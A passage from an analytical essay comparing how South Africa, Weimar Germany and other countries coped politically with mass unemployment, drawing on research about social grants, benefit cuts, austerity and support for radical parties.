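Under apartheid, the system of white-minority rule that ended in 1994, the state barred most Black South Africans from living in the cities unless an employer there wanted them. It moved millions into crowded rural "homelands" with little industry, restricted Black businesses and spent very little on Black schools. Many people still live so far from employers that the bus fare makes it very hard to look for work.

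Meanwhile, the old employers of unskilled workers were cutting jobs. From the 1960s, white farmers replaced labourers with machines, and the gold mines, which employed about half a million people in the late 1980s, now employ fewer than 100,000. Schools have not prepared young people for other work. In an international reading test in 2021, 81 per cent of South African children in their fourth year of school could not understand what they read.

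Jeremy Seekings and Nicoli Nattrass argue in *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa* (2005) that governments before and after 1994 favoured an economy of productive, fairly well-paid jobs. This suited employers with modern factories and the unions representing their workers, but it left little room for labour-intensive firms. The unions respond that many of the lowest wages are still too low to live on. Studies of the national minimum wage introduced in 2019 have found few job losses, so wage rules are probably a smaller cause of unemployment than the book's argument suggests.

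Poor countries with few formal jobs usually have many street traders and small workshops, but South Africa has relatively few. About 15 per cent of its workers are self-employed, compared with at least 30 per cent in a typical middle-income country, according to Econ3x3's *Promises and limits* (2026), a summary of new research by three South African economists. The economists calculate that closing the gap would nearly halve unemployment if nothing else changed.

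### Grants for people who cannot work, then for people who can

A worker who loses a formal job can draw unemployment insurance for up to a year, but people who have never had such a job get nothing from it. The state supports them mainly through tax-funded cash payments called social grants. Until 2020 these went only to people the state did not expect to work, chiefly children, the elderly and disabled people, so an unemployed adult depended on a mother's pension or a child's grant.

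In 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant as a temporary response to the pandemic. It was the first grant for unemployed working-age adults. The table compares the amounts in 2023 with the food poverty line, which is the cost of enough food for one person and was then R777 a month.

| Grant | Who qualifies | Rand per month | Share of food poverty line |
|---|---|---|---|
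| Old-age grant | Poorer people aged 60 and over | 2,090 | 269% |
| Child support grant | Carers of children in poorer households | 510 | 66% |
| SRD grant | Unemployed adults with almost no income | 350 | 45% |

The SRD grant has since risen only to R370. Statistics South Africa's *National Poverty Lines* (2026) puts the food poverty line at R868 and the highest of its three lines, which also allows for housing, clothes and transport, at R2,962. The grant is therefore about 43 per cent of the food line and an eighth of the highest line.

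The state pays about 26 million grants a month, roughly 8 million of them SRD grants. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that 40 per cent of South Africans benefit, including children whose parents collect grants for them, up from a quarter twenty years ago. The grants cost 3.6 per cent of GDP in 2025/26. Bhorat and Köhler (2024), in *The Labour Market Effects of Cash Transfers to the Unemployed*, put the median for upper-middle-income countries at 1.4 per cent.

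Few people pay for the grants directly. Between 7 and 8 million South Africans pay personal income tax, and fewer than a million of them pay more than half of the total. Everyone pays value-added tax on most goods, but when the government tried to raise it in 2025, opposition within its own coalition forced it to drop the increase. Interest on the public debt already costs more than all the grants combined.

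A larger grant would strain that budget. Paying R868 a month to all 13.2 million people in the broader unemployment count would cost about R137 billion a year, nearly half of the R290 billion that the government now spends on grants.

### What the grants did for poverty and work

Bhorat and Köhler reviewed earlier research and found good evidence that grants have reduced hunger and improved health and school attendance. The grants have also reduced income poverty and, to a lesser extent, inequality, though the evidence for this is mostly descriptive. Two in three South Africans live with someone who receives a grant, so the money reaches well beyond the people who qualify.

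Many people fear that a grant for unemployed adults discourages work. To test this, Bhorat and Köhler followed people through a national labour survey in 2020 and 2021. Because people began receiving the SRD grant at different times, they could use a difference-in-differences design, as in the research on East German towns. The survey did not directly identify who received the grant, so they had to infer it. The newer study in Econ3x3 repeated the comparison for 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic was distorting the labour market less. Both found that recipients became more likely to look for work and to have it (in percentage points):

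| Effect of receiving the grant | 2020–21 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a job | +4.4 | +3.4 |
| Trying to start a business | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Having a job | +6.0 | +2.2 |

The R350 grant probably raised job search and employment at first because it paid for taxis, phone data and a little stock to sell. But the effect on employment disappeared within two or three quarters, because most recipients who looked for work found no vacancies. Losing the grant had a larger effect than receiving it, reducing job search by 7.1 points and employment by nearly 3.

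The newer study also found that when one person received the grant, other unemployed people in the household looked for work slightly less. The economists see this as a sensible response to having a little more money in a place with few jobs. Both studies suggest that cash relieves hardship but creates few jobs, so South Africa cannot expect its grants to reduce unemployment enough that people no longer need them.

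### Protest about taps and toilets

South Africans protest often. Municipal IQ, a firm that tracks large protests against local government, counted more than 200 in 2018, and the total is much higher if small protests are included. Residents block roads with burning tyres, and some protests end in clashes with the police. Most protests are about water, electricity, housing or corrupt councillors, and few are mainly about unemployment.

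Javeline's work on blame in Russia suggests a reason. People can blame the municipality for a dry tap, but they can blame a lack of jobs on apartheid, employers, unions, schools or the government. Unemployed people are also hard to organise, as Poland's early retirees were, and the main unions represent workers with jobs.

South Africans sometimes blame foreigners for unemployment. In May 2008 mobs attacked migrants from other African countries, whom they accused of taking jobs and houses, and 62 people died. Smaller attacks have followed every few years.

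### July 2021

South Africa's worst unrest since 1994 began over the jailing of former president Jacob Zuma on 7 July 2021. He had been found in contempt of court for refusing to testify to an inquiry into corruption during his presidency. His supporters blocked motorways and burned lorries in his home province, KwaZulu-Natal. Crowds then looted shopping centres and warehouses there and in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. More than 350 people died in about ten days, many of them in crushes and shootings. In Phoenix, a mostly Indian suburb of Durban, more than 30 people died, most of them Black. Many of them died after residents had set up roadblocks. It took some 25,000 soldiers to restore order.

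President Cyril Ramaphosa called the violence a failed insurrection. In 2024 the South African Human Rights Commission found signs of planning, especially in the attacks on infrastructure, but no evidence connecting the unrest to Zuma's imprisonment. Others attribute the unrest to hunger. Many looters took food and nappies, the country was under a new lockdown, and the government had let the SRD grant lapse at the end of April.

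Both explanations are probably partly right, but poverty cannot explain where the riots happened. The Eastern Cape had the country's highest unemployment, at almost half the labour force, but stayed mostly calm. Unemployment left many people with little to lose, and a split inside the governing African National Congress (ANC) set off the riots.

On 25 July Ramaphosa announced that the SRD grant would return. The pandemic was another good reason to bring it back, but the timing fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of concessions. Ministers have since avoided a permanent commitment and extended the grant only for short periods, which also fits the theory.

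South Africa's constitution includes a right to social assistance, which gives people another way to hold the government to its promises. In January 2025 a high court struck down several of the rules on who may claim the SRD grant and ordered the government to increase it progressively, but the government appealed. The result is still pending, Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, and the treasury insists that a permanent basic income for unemployed adults must wait for the ruling. Officials hope to put that policy to the cabinet by March 2027. The SRD grant runs until March 2028. In February 2026 Ramaphosa promised to make it permanent, but the finance minister did not mention this in his October budget statement, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026).

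### Crime

Violent crime kills far more people than riots do. Police recorded about 27,500 murders in the year to March 2023, about 45 per 100,000 people, against a world average of about 6. The murder rate fell by more than half between 1994 and 2011, when unemployment was already very high, and then rose by about half over the next eleven years. Much of the change must therefore come from policing, guns, alcohol and organised crime rather than unemployment.

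### The ANC's decline

The ANC led the struggle against apartheid and once won 70 per cent of the vote. In the 2024 national election it won 40 per cent and lost its majority for the first time. It accepted the result and formed a coalition that included its main rival, the market-friendly Democratic Alliance (DA).

In the local elections of November 2026, the ANC's share of the vote fell to 30.76 per cent, from about 45.6 per cent in 2021. The DA won 24.64 per cent and uMkhonto weSizwe (MK), led by Zuma, won 9.76 per cent, according to Xinhua's *South Africa's ANC remains largest party despite vote decline* (2026). Turnout rose from 46 to 52 per cent. The ANC now controls 54 of 213 councils, down from 122 after the previous election, according to Steyn's *South Africa* (2026).

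The result was an upheaval among the parties, but only part of the vote went to radical ones. MK wants parliament to have the final say over the constitution. The Economic Freedom Fighters, who want to nationalise mines and banks, fell from 10.5 to 6.4 per cent, according to the tally reproduced in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). ActionSA, which takes a hard line on illegal immigration, almost tripled its share, to 5 per cent. The DA, which promises competent government and is cautious about redistribution, gained the most among the older parties.

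Voters were mainly angry about failing water and electricity supplies, uncollected rubbish and corruption, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ANC is humbled by its worst election results* (2026). Grants evidently did not win the ANC lasting loyalty, since it lost more than half its support while the number of people benefiting doubled. Similarly, Daniel de Kadt and Evan Lieberman's *Nuanced Accountability* (2020) found that dominant parties in southern African democracies tended to lose votes where public services had improved. It suggests that voters come to expect more and also notice more corruption.

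### Has South Africa absorbed its unemployment?

South Africa has arguably absorbed mass unemployment without losing its democracy. The country has held regular elections since 1994, a court imprisoned a former president, and the ruling party accepted the loss of its majority peacefully. With far less money than Germany or Finland, the state makes monthly payments to millions of people, which keep many of them from going hungry. On this view, modest payments are enough to sustain a democracy for decades, even when two in five people who want work cannot get it.

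The argument against counting South Africa as a success is that absorption, as defined here, also requires people to keep an income when they are out of work. When the SRD grant began, it was worth 6 per cent of the median monthly wage, a smaller share than even the American payments replaced after the China shock. Many South Africans have no earlier wage to compare the grant with, but it buys less than half of a person's food, which is too little by any standard. Relatives with jobs or pensions cover the rest, which spreads the cost of unemployment to people who are often poor themselves.

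The second answer is better. The constitutional order has survived the loss of incomes, but some of the reasons for the calm are hard to copy. People who have never had a steady job have no loss of status to resent, unlike a steelworker or an accountant who is dismissed at 45. For thirty years, the ANC also benefited from the gratitude of voters who remembered apartheid. People born after 1994 are now in their thirties or younger, the age group with the highest unemployment, and they don't have that reason to be grateful to the party.

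## Germany, 1930 to 1933: a democracy that did not survive

South Africa has kept its democracy through decades of mass unemployment, with grants too small to buy enough food. Germany had compulsory unemployment insurance for most employees when the Great Depression began, yet its democracy collapsed. The *Weimar Republic*, the parliamentary state founded after Germany lost the First World War, lost its last government with a democratic majority in March 1930. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by July his Nazi Party was the only legal party.

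| Year | Registered unemployed (yearly average) | Nazi vote | Communist vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 1.4 million | 2.6% | 10.6% |
| 1929 | 1.9 million | no election | no election |
| 1930 | 3.1 million | 18.3% | 13.1% |
| 1931 | 4.5 million | no election | no election |
| 1932, July | 5.6 million | 37.3% | 14.3% |
| 1932, November | 5.6 million | 33.1% | 16.9% |
| 1933, March | 4.8 million | 43.9% | 12.3% |

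Between 1928 and 1932 registered unemployment rose by about 4.2 million, or 13 per cent of a workforce of 32 million. More jobs than that were lost, because many people stopped registering once they could no longer claim benefits. The often-quoted peak of 30 per cent is a share of employees, which excludes the millions who worked for themselves or on a family farm. Relative to the workforce, the shock was close to Finland's in the 1990s, which brought no radical party to power.

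### An insurance fund built for mild unemployment

The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the unemployment insurance law by a large majority in July 1927. Unions had wanted it for years, but a centre-right coalition brought it in, according to the introduction to *Reichstag Debate on the Unemployment Insurance Act (1927)* in German History in Documents and Images. Employers and workers each paid half of a contribution that began at 3 per cent of wages.

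Unemployment benefits depended on former pay and family size. According to Hansard (1930), the record of the British parliament, a single German worker in the highest wage classes got 35 per cent of a standard wage that year, and each dependant added 5 per cent, up to a total of 60 per cent. On a standard wage of 63 marks a week, a single man received about 22 marks and a man with five dependants received 37.80. The lowest-paid workers could get up to 80 per cent. The insurance normally paid for 26 weeks. After that, people had to apply for a means-tested benefit, and finally for relief from their town.

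Contributions to the unemployment insurance fund covered only about 800,000 claimants. The historian Bernd Weisbrod traces this low figure to employers' and unions' confidence in modernised industry. In the winter of 1928–29, before the Depression, unemployment reached about three million and the fund had to borrow from the government.

Five parties then governed together under Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat. The People's Party, which was close to employers, wanted the unemployment insurance fund to spend no more than it collected in contributions, while the Social Democrats refused to accept lower benefits (*Crisis in Berlin*, Evening Post, New Zealand, 1930). Müller's government resigned on 27 March 1930 over whether to raise contributions from 3.5 to 4 per cent of wages.

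A difference of half a percentage point was hardly enough to bring down a government that wanted to stay together. The Weimar Republic's *March 1930*, an online chronology, also cites the right's growing hostility towards the Social Democrats as a cause, and President Paul von Hindenburg's advisers were already planning a government without them. But the insurance crisis triggered the collapse, because the coalition could no longer put off its most basic disagreement, over who should pay for the unemployed.

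### Why a capable state cut its benefits

The new chancellor, Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party, had no majority, so he relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees that parliament could repeal only afterwards. When the Reichstag repealed his first austerity decree in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it, and in the September election the Nazis became the second-largest party. The Social Democrats then let Brüning's decrees stand. Voting to repeal them could have led to another dissolution, according to The Weimar Republic's *December 1930*, and the party had won small concessions, such as freeing the unemployed from health insurance contributions.

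Further decrees in 1931 raised nearly all the main national taxes, cut civil servants' pay and shortened the time people could draw benefits. For a time the government excluded almost everyone under 21 from welfare. In June 1932 Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, reduced insurance benefits by about a fifth and imposed a means test after six weeks.

Germany had the offices and records to pay its unemployed, which Russia lacked in the 1990s, but it did not have the money. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Tax revenue fell as the economy shrank, and after 1930 neither the national government nor the states and towns could borrow on international markets. Germany was also on the gold standard, which fixed the value of the mark in gold and prevented the central bank from creating money to cover the gap. Any extra benefits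 therefore had to come from taxes or from another part of the budget. Polanyi's account of the interwar collapse, as The Ideas Letter retells it, rests on this link between the gold standard and hardship at home.

Brüning also had a political reason for austerity. Germany still owed *reparations*, the payments the victors had imposed after the war, and he hoped that visible suffering would persuade them to cancel the debt. Many Germans also feared any policy that reminded them of the hyperinflation of 1923. Historians still argue over whether he had a choice, but he probably had very little until the summer of 1931. That June the creditors suspended reparations, and in July Germany began to restrict sending money abroad. Britain and Sweden left the gold standard in September. Yet Brüning issued another harsh decree in December.

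Between 1930 and 1932 the states' spending fell by about 25 per cent in cash terms and the national government's by 30 per cent. Prices were falling too, so the real cuts were 8 and 14 per cent, but the number of unemployed people nearly doubled in the same two years. Towns made about 40 per cent of all the cuts, and they were also responsible for unemployed people whose insurance had run out.

### The unemployed and the working poor

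Most of the unemployed did not vote for Hitler. This is hard to test because the ballot was secret and nobody ran opinion polls. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) used *ecological inference*, which estimates how groups of people behaved from the totals for the areas where they lived.

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, 300 of them self-employed, and 800 vote Nazi. Only 200 vote any other way, so at least 100 of the self-employed must vote Nazi. Limits like this are certain, but the range between them is often wide. King and colleagues calculated the limits for 681 districts, then used a statistical model to estimate the most likely figures within them. They did this separately for Protestant and Catholic areas with low, medium and high unemployment.

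In July 1932, 31 per cent of eligible voters voted Nazi. The share was lower among unemployed people, who turned mainly to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among what King and colleagues call the "working poor": shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers, relatives who helped in a family business, and domestic and farm servants. These people had lost much of their income but were at little risk of unemployment. Factory and office workers who still had jobs voted Nazi at about the national rate.

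Religion affected how people voted as much as work did. About 44 per cent of Protestants voted Nazi, compared with 16 per cent of Catholics, whose church campaigned against the party and had its own network of welfare organisations. Catholic servants and farm workers mostly stayed with the Centre Party. In Protestant areas, about half of those who had not voted or had supported tiny parties in 1930 voted Nazi in July 1932.

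These estimates are uncertain. The model estimates 30 unknown figures from 11 known totals, and it takes people's occupations from a 1933 census. It puts Nazi support among the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment at more than 90 per cent, which is hard to believe of any large group. In Catholic areas with high unemployment, it estimates that the self-employed voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Centre, which King and colleagues cannot explain. The finding about the unemployed is more reliable, because earlier research had reached it by other methods.

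The German case is awkward for the compensation thesis because unemployment insurance covered only employees who lost their jobs. A grocer whose customers were out of work had no claim on it, and he paid higher taxes while his sales fell. More generous benefits might have kept some workers from the Communists, but they would have helped the Nazis' strongest supporters only indirectly, by giving their customers more to spend.

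### Austerity and the Nazi vote

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tested whether the spending cuts and tax increases themselves won votes for the Nazis. They used spending figures for 98 cities and tax figures for about 1,000 districts, and compared each place with itself across the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. They also accounted for unemployment and local economic output.

A collapsing local economy may have both led a city to cut its spending and won votes for the Nazis. To separate the effect of the cuts from that of the collapse, the study used a version of the shift-share design, based on how much each city had depended on money from the national government before the cuts. If Berlin reduced its payments to every city by 20 per cent, a city that got half its budget from those payments would lose 10 per cent of its spending, while a city that got a tenth would lose 2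 per cent. The difference comes from arrangements made in 1929, not from the cities' own decisions.

The Nazi vote was between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation higher where austerity was one standard deviation harsher. Estimates based on national payments were somewhat larger than those from the simple comparison. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest effect of any spending category. Tax increases mattered more in rural districts and in places with many self-employed people and civil servants, which fits what King and colleagues found about the working poor.

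The Nazis also did better on the side with more austerity when neighbouring districts across a state border had similar economies but different state budgets. In the larger cities, death rates were higher where health spending had fallen more, and the Nazis gained more there. This suggests that suffering contributed to the Nazi vote, though the evidence comes from only about 50 cities.

Good evidence shows that austerity helped the Nazis, but austerity cannot explain most of their rise. The party's first big jump, from 2.6 to 18.3 per cent of the vote, came only two months after Brüning's first decree, when hardly anyone had felt the cuts. Comparisons between places also cannot explain a swing that happened nearly everywhere. The failure of the Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, in July 1931 added up to 2.5 points to the Nazi vote in the cities most exposed to it. The party also drew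 on nationalism and antisemitism that were much older than the slump.

In the second half of 1932 Papen introduced some tax credits and public works, and the creditors agreed to end reparations. The Nazi vote fell by four points in November. But Nazis and Communists together still held more than half the seats, so no democratic government could have a majority. Papen, by then out of office, persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler to lead a cabinet made up mostly of conservatives, who expected to control him. In March 1933, after the police had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, the Reichstag gave Hitler the power to make laws without it. Only the Social Democrats voted against. The unemployed had not revolted, and a small group of conservatives who preferred Hitler to a return to parliamentary government made the final decision to appoint him.

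### Democracies that survived the same slump

Other countries had a depression without losing their democracy. The economic historians de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, collected the results of 171 elections in 28 countries between the wars. They counted votes for parties that wanted to replace the political system itself. These are their figures for the extreme right in some of the countries:

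| Country | Last election before or in 1929 | Highest share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6% | 43.2% |
| Romania | 1.2% | 25.1% |
| Hungary | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| Belgium | 0% | 18.6% |
| Netherlands | 0% | 4.2% |
| Sweden | 0% | 0.7% |
| Britain | 0% | 0% |
| United States | 0% | 0% |

The German peak includes the German National People's Party, which had moved to the extreme right by then. On average across all the countries, the extreme right rose from 1 to 7 per cent, while the Communists gained little.

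The extreme right grew when the economy had done badly for three years or more, while a single bad year had little effect. It also gained more in countries that had lost the First World War and in those that had not been democracies before 1914. In older democracies, the link between the economy and support for the extreme right almost disappeared. Economic decline explains only part of the German result. De Bromhead and colleagues estimate that in a country that was not an older democracy, a slump like Germany's would add about 8 points to the extreme right's vote share, far less than the Nazi party gained.

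Benefits do not explain why some democracies survived. The United States had no national unemployment insurance until 1935, although about a quarter of its workers were unemployed in 1933. Britain cut unemployment benefit by a tenth in 1931. But American voters could replace Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt, who took the country off the gold standard and started relief and public works within months. In Sweden the Social Democrats took office in 1932, and the next year they agreed to support farm prices if the farmers' party voted for public works. The deal helped both workers and small farmers, groups that in Germany moved to opposite political extremes. Germans who opposed Brüning's policies had no such choice, because the largest democratic party outside the government was keeping him in power.

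### Are rich democracies safe?

*What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues, offers the most reassuring evidence for rich countries. It records when democracies and dictatorships began and ended in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 prices, could expect to last about eight years, and one with between $4,000 and $6,000 about a hundred. No democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income above $6,055 per person, Argentina's level in the mid-1970s and roughly $18,000 in today's prices. Above that line, 32 democracies had lasted a combined 736 years.

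Germany in 1932 had about half that income, so the collapse of its democracy does not contradict the finding. But Sweden was no richer at the time and its democracy survived, so below that level, a country's income does little to predict whether its democracy will last.

Later evidence mostly supports the rule. After 2008 Greece lost about a quarter of its output, and unemployment reached 27 per cent in 2013. Greece was tied to the euro much as Germany had been tied to gold, and its creditors demanded deep cuts. The old governing parties lost most of their voters, and a neo-Nazi party, Golden Dawn, entered parliament with about 7 per cent of the vote. Greece kept holding elections, and in 2020 a court convicted Golden Dawn's leaders of running a criminal organisation. *Why Democracies Survive*, a *Journal of Democracy* essay covering 1920 to 2019, concludes that democracies whose wealth comes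 from industry are very likely to last. It treats oil states separately and names Turkey as an outlier.

The main objection is that elected leaders can weaken a democracy without abolishing it, which a count of democracies and dictatorships misses. *Democratic Transitions*, by Epstein, Bates and colleagues, added a third category, partial democracy, and found it to be important and poorly understood. Hungary was well above Przeworski's line when Orbán began to weaken its courts and media in 2010. Hitler also came to power through legal steps, which makes it harder to treat a legal takeover as a milder danger. But Hungarians could still vote Orbán out after sixteen years, while within a few months Germans could no longer remove Hitler. Germany today, where the AfD leads a state government under the existing constitution, is much closer to Hungary's situation than to its own in 1933.

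Wealth therefore seems to protect elections better than it protects courts, newspapers or the rights of minorities. The rule is also a limited guide to how a mass shock would affect rich countries, because it uses average income, which can be high even when a large part of the population has lost its earnings. No rich democracy in the data lost a quarter of its jobs within a few years and had to pay for the consequences alone. East Germany came closest, but West Germany paid for the consequences there.

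## What the eight cases show when set side by side

Germany after 1928 and Finland after 1990 had shocks of similar size, yet only Germany lost its democracy. The table's ratings of state capacity are judgements based on what each state managed to do. The table leaves out Britain's import shock before 1914 because nobody counted the jobs lost.

| Case | Jobs lost | Time taken | Who lost them | What the state did | State capacity | Instability |
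|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 2000 | 1% of working-age adults | 7 years | Factory workers, mostly in low-wage areas | Replaced a tenth to a fifth of lost income | Strong | Party upheaval inside the two main parties |
| Britain, from the late 1970s | 7% | Under 10 years | Factory workers, miners | Paid sickness benefits, cut them after 2010 | Strong | Unrest in 1984–85, party upheaval from the 2010s |
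| Finland, 1990–93 | 17% | 3 years | All industries, builders most | Paid earnings-related benefits, trimmed them | Strong | None until party upheaval in 2011 |
| Sweden, 1990–93 | 12% | 3 years | Factory workers and builders, later public employees | Paid benefits, trained people, raised taxes | Strong | Little until party upheaval in the 2010s |
| East Germany, 1990–94 | 33% | 4 years | Workers in industry and farming | Paid pensions, short-time work and training | Strong, with western help | Limited unrest, party upheaval decades later |
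| Poland, 1990s | 15% | A few years | State-firm workers | Let people retire early | Moderate | Many small strikes |
| Hungary, 1990s | 25% | A few years | State-firm workers | Let people retire early | Moderate | Mostly mild protest |
| Russia, 1990s | 15% | Most of the decade | Few dismissed, many unpaid | Left wages and pensions unpaid | Weak | Regime breakdown in 1993 |
| China, 1995–2005 | A seventh to a third of city jobs | 10 years | State-firm workers | Paid early pensions and small allowances, arrested organisers | Strong on order, uneven on benefits | Frequent local unrest |
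| South Africa, since the 1990s | No single loss, a third unemployed | Decades | Young people, many of whom never had a job | Paid small cash grants | Moderate | Riots in 2021, party upheaval |
| Germany, 1928–32 | At least 13% | 4 years | Factory and office workers | Paid insurance, then cut it | Strong, but short of money | Regime breakdown |

The size of the job losses was a poor predictor of the instability that followed. The United States had the smallest losses in the table but still went through party upheaval, while East Germany had the largest and saw only limited unrest.

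The speed of job losses doesn't explain the outcomes any better. East Germany stayed stable after losing a third of its jobs in four years, even though fast losses leave people less time to save, retrain or move. Western money arrived as fast as the jobs disappeared. The length of the hardship has more support as an explanation, since de Bromhead and colleagues found that the extreme right gained between the wars only after about three bad years.

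### Generous benefits

If the compensation thesis is right, politics should have been calmest in the countries that paid the most. Finland, Sweden and East Germany fit that prediction in the 1990s. South Africa is the strongest evidence against it, because its constitution has survived about thirty years of mass unemployment even though its grant for unemployed adults buys less than half of a person's food.

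Low payments may still push voters towards radical parties, and researchers can test that on far more than eight cases. *Compensation, austerity and populism* (2026), by Chase Foster and Jeffry Frieden, covers 134 national elections in 16 Western European countries from 1990 to 2021. Populist parties, which claim to defend ordinary people against a self-serving elite and can be on the left or the right, won fewer votes where governments spent more on unemployment insurance and on helping people back to work. The result held after allowing for unemployment, growth, immigration and industrial decline. The effect was strongest among people who had been unemployed for long periods and among current or former union members, according to King's College London's *Could better welfare support curb rise of populism?* (2026).

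An earlier draft, Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, gives the size of the effect for a somewhat different set of 189 elections, including some for the European Parliament. Where spending on labour market programmes was one standard deviation above average, the predicted populist vote was 7.2 per cent instead of 10.5. Spending also seemed to weaken the political effect of industrial decline. A decline one standard deviation faster went with about 6.3 more points for populist parties in a country with average spending, but only about 1.8 more in a country that spent one standard deviation more.

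Cash benefits account for most of this. Spending on training and job placement had no clear link with the overall populist vote, but in surveys it was associated with more support for the radical right.

Some of the figures in the draft are too large to be the effect of spending alone. One is the estimate that raising labour market spending by a quarter would lower the chance that an average voter supports a populist party from 13 to 7 per cent. Yet Denmark has long been among the biggest spenders on the unemployed, and the Danish People's Party still won 21 per cent of the vote in 2015. Foster and Frieden make no strong causal claim, because countries that spend more also differ in many other ways.

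The political scientist Jane Gingrich reached a different conclusion when she studied voters in jobs that machines can do. According to Foster and Frieden, she found that compensation had "weak or inconsistent" effects and may even have strengthened the far right. *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a short summary from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), gives her explanation. Automation lowers people's incomes, which moves them to the left, and their status, which moves them to the populist right. Benefits replace some of the lost income but don't restore status.

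Both findings can be true, because they concern different people and different parties. Most people in automatable jobs are still working, so they pay for unemployment benefits without receiving any. They resemble the German grocer of 1932, who was losing money but had no claim on the insurance fund. The effect Foster and Frieden found was strongest among people who had been out of work for months. Foster and Frieden also counted left-wing populists. When they looked at the radical right alone, they found no clear link between benefit cuts since 1995 and how people voted.

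The kind of programme and the kind of job matter too. *Labour market policies and support for populist radical right parties*, which uses surveys from 14 countries, finds that the same labour policy affects different workers' votes differently. It suggests that strong job protection, or more spending on active labour market policy, may push some groups further towards the radical right, including highly specialised workers and people in routine, low-skilled jobs. Other survey research finds that in countries where governments redistribute more, economically vulnerable people are less likely to vote for the radical right, but people with moderate views on migration are more likely to.

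Comparing the eight cases may also understate what compensation achieves, because governments often pay when they fear trouble. The German government announced its recovery programme for the East during demonstrations, and South Africa brought back its grant within weeks of the 2021 riots. Payments and unrest can therefore occur together even if the payments reduced the unrest.

### Benefit cuts

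Britain after 2010, Sweden after 2006 and Germany after 1930 all cut support for people who had little else, and radical parties grew in each of them. In Foster and Frieden's draft, a 20 per cent cut in labour market spending since 1995 was similarly associated with a rise of six or seven points in the likelihood of voting populist.

One weakness of that figure is that Foster and Frieden divide spending by the unemployment rate, so their measure can fall without any change in the law. If unemployment doubles and spending rises by only 60 per cent, the measure falls by a fifth. Recessions may therefore have caused some of the falls they count as cuts.

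Baccini and Sattler (2024), in *Austerity, Economic Vulnerability, and Populism*, avoided this problem by adding up the spending cuts and tax rises set out in governments' budget documents. They matched these with up to 99 elections in 12 Western European countries between 1986 and 2018. They scored each district from 0 to 10 by how populist its parties were, weighting each party by its votes, and compared regions with many low-skilled workers to regions with few.

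Where governments had imposed almost no austerity, the predicted score was only 0.2 per cent higher in a region with many low-skilled workers than in one with few. Where austerity was average, it was 4.6 per cent higher. This effect is modest, at less than half a point on the scale, and the radical right gained most. The effect was similar in regions with many factory workers or routine jobs, and it also appeared when the economy was growing normally.

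Baccini and Sattler could not separate the effect of lost income from the effect of feeling that the government does not care, and Fetzer's British survey suggests that this feeling is part of the reaction. They also had to assume more than a single-country study would, because governments choose when to cut spending. *Austerity and Populism* (2026), a review of the research, also concludes that austerity moves vulnerable voters to parties outside the mainstream, even when governments survive it.

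Finland in the 1990s fits this explanation least well. Baccini and Sattler expect vulnerable voters to turn to populists when the established parties all support the cuts. After 1995, Finland's government included nearly every large party except the Centre Party, which had begun the cuts, yet the radical right made no breakthrough until 2011. The populist Rural Party was collapsing in the 1990s, so Finns who were angry about the cuts had hardly any radical party to vote for.

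Cuts can also lead to unrest. Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and Anarchy*, found more unrest after budget cuts in European countries from 1919 to 2008. Spending cuts had a strong effect and tax rises only a small one, and economic downturns did not explain the link. Social Europe's *Austerity Erodes The Governments That Impose It* reports more recent estimates that austerity made anti-government demonstrations 7.5 percentage points more likely in the short term and general strikes 7.8 points more likely. The small effect of tax rises may be one reason Sweden stayed calm in the 1990s, since about half of its deficit reduction came from higher taxes.

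### State capacity and money

Poland and Russia are the clearest evidence that state capacity matters. They lost a similar share of their jobs, but Poland kept paying benefits while Russia fell months behind.

Weimar Germany is the strongest evidence among the eight cases that state capacity alone does not explain the outcomes, because its state was capable but could not borrow. Finland could run deficits and let its currency fall, and East Germany had a rich partner that could borrow. The ability to borrow in a slump therefore distinguishes Weimar Germany from Finland better than state capacity does. But access to credit does not fully explain the outcomes either, since Greece lost it after 2010 and remained a democracy.

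### Losses concentrated in a few regions

When one region loses its main industry, shops close, tax revenue falls and young people leave, so people who still have jobs suffer too. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) measured how voters react by applying the shift-share design to Chinese imports in 198 regions of 15 Western European countries, covering 76 elections between 1988 and 2007. As in their work on Brexit, they used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument.

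Colantone and Stanig compared a region at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th. The difference, about €50 of extra imports per worker over the two years before an election, raised the radical right's share of the vote by about 0.7 points, when its average share was 5 per cent. Service workers and public employees reacted about as strongly as others, although Chinese goods did not threaten their jobs directly. They take this as evidence that people vote on the condition of their area as well as their own.

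Colantone and Stanig also explain why these voters did not turn to parties that promised more welfare. Capital can move abroad to avoid taxes, and politicians who promise compensation in exchange for open trade can later break that promise. Voters who no longer believe they will be compensated may prefer what Colantone and Stanig call *economic nationalism*, which combines trade barriers, national pride and lower taxes at home.

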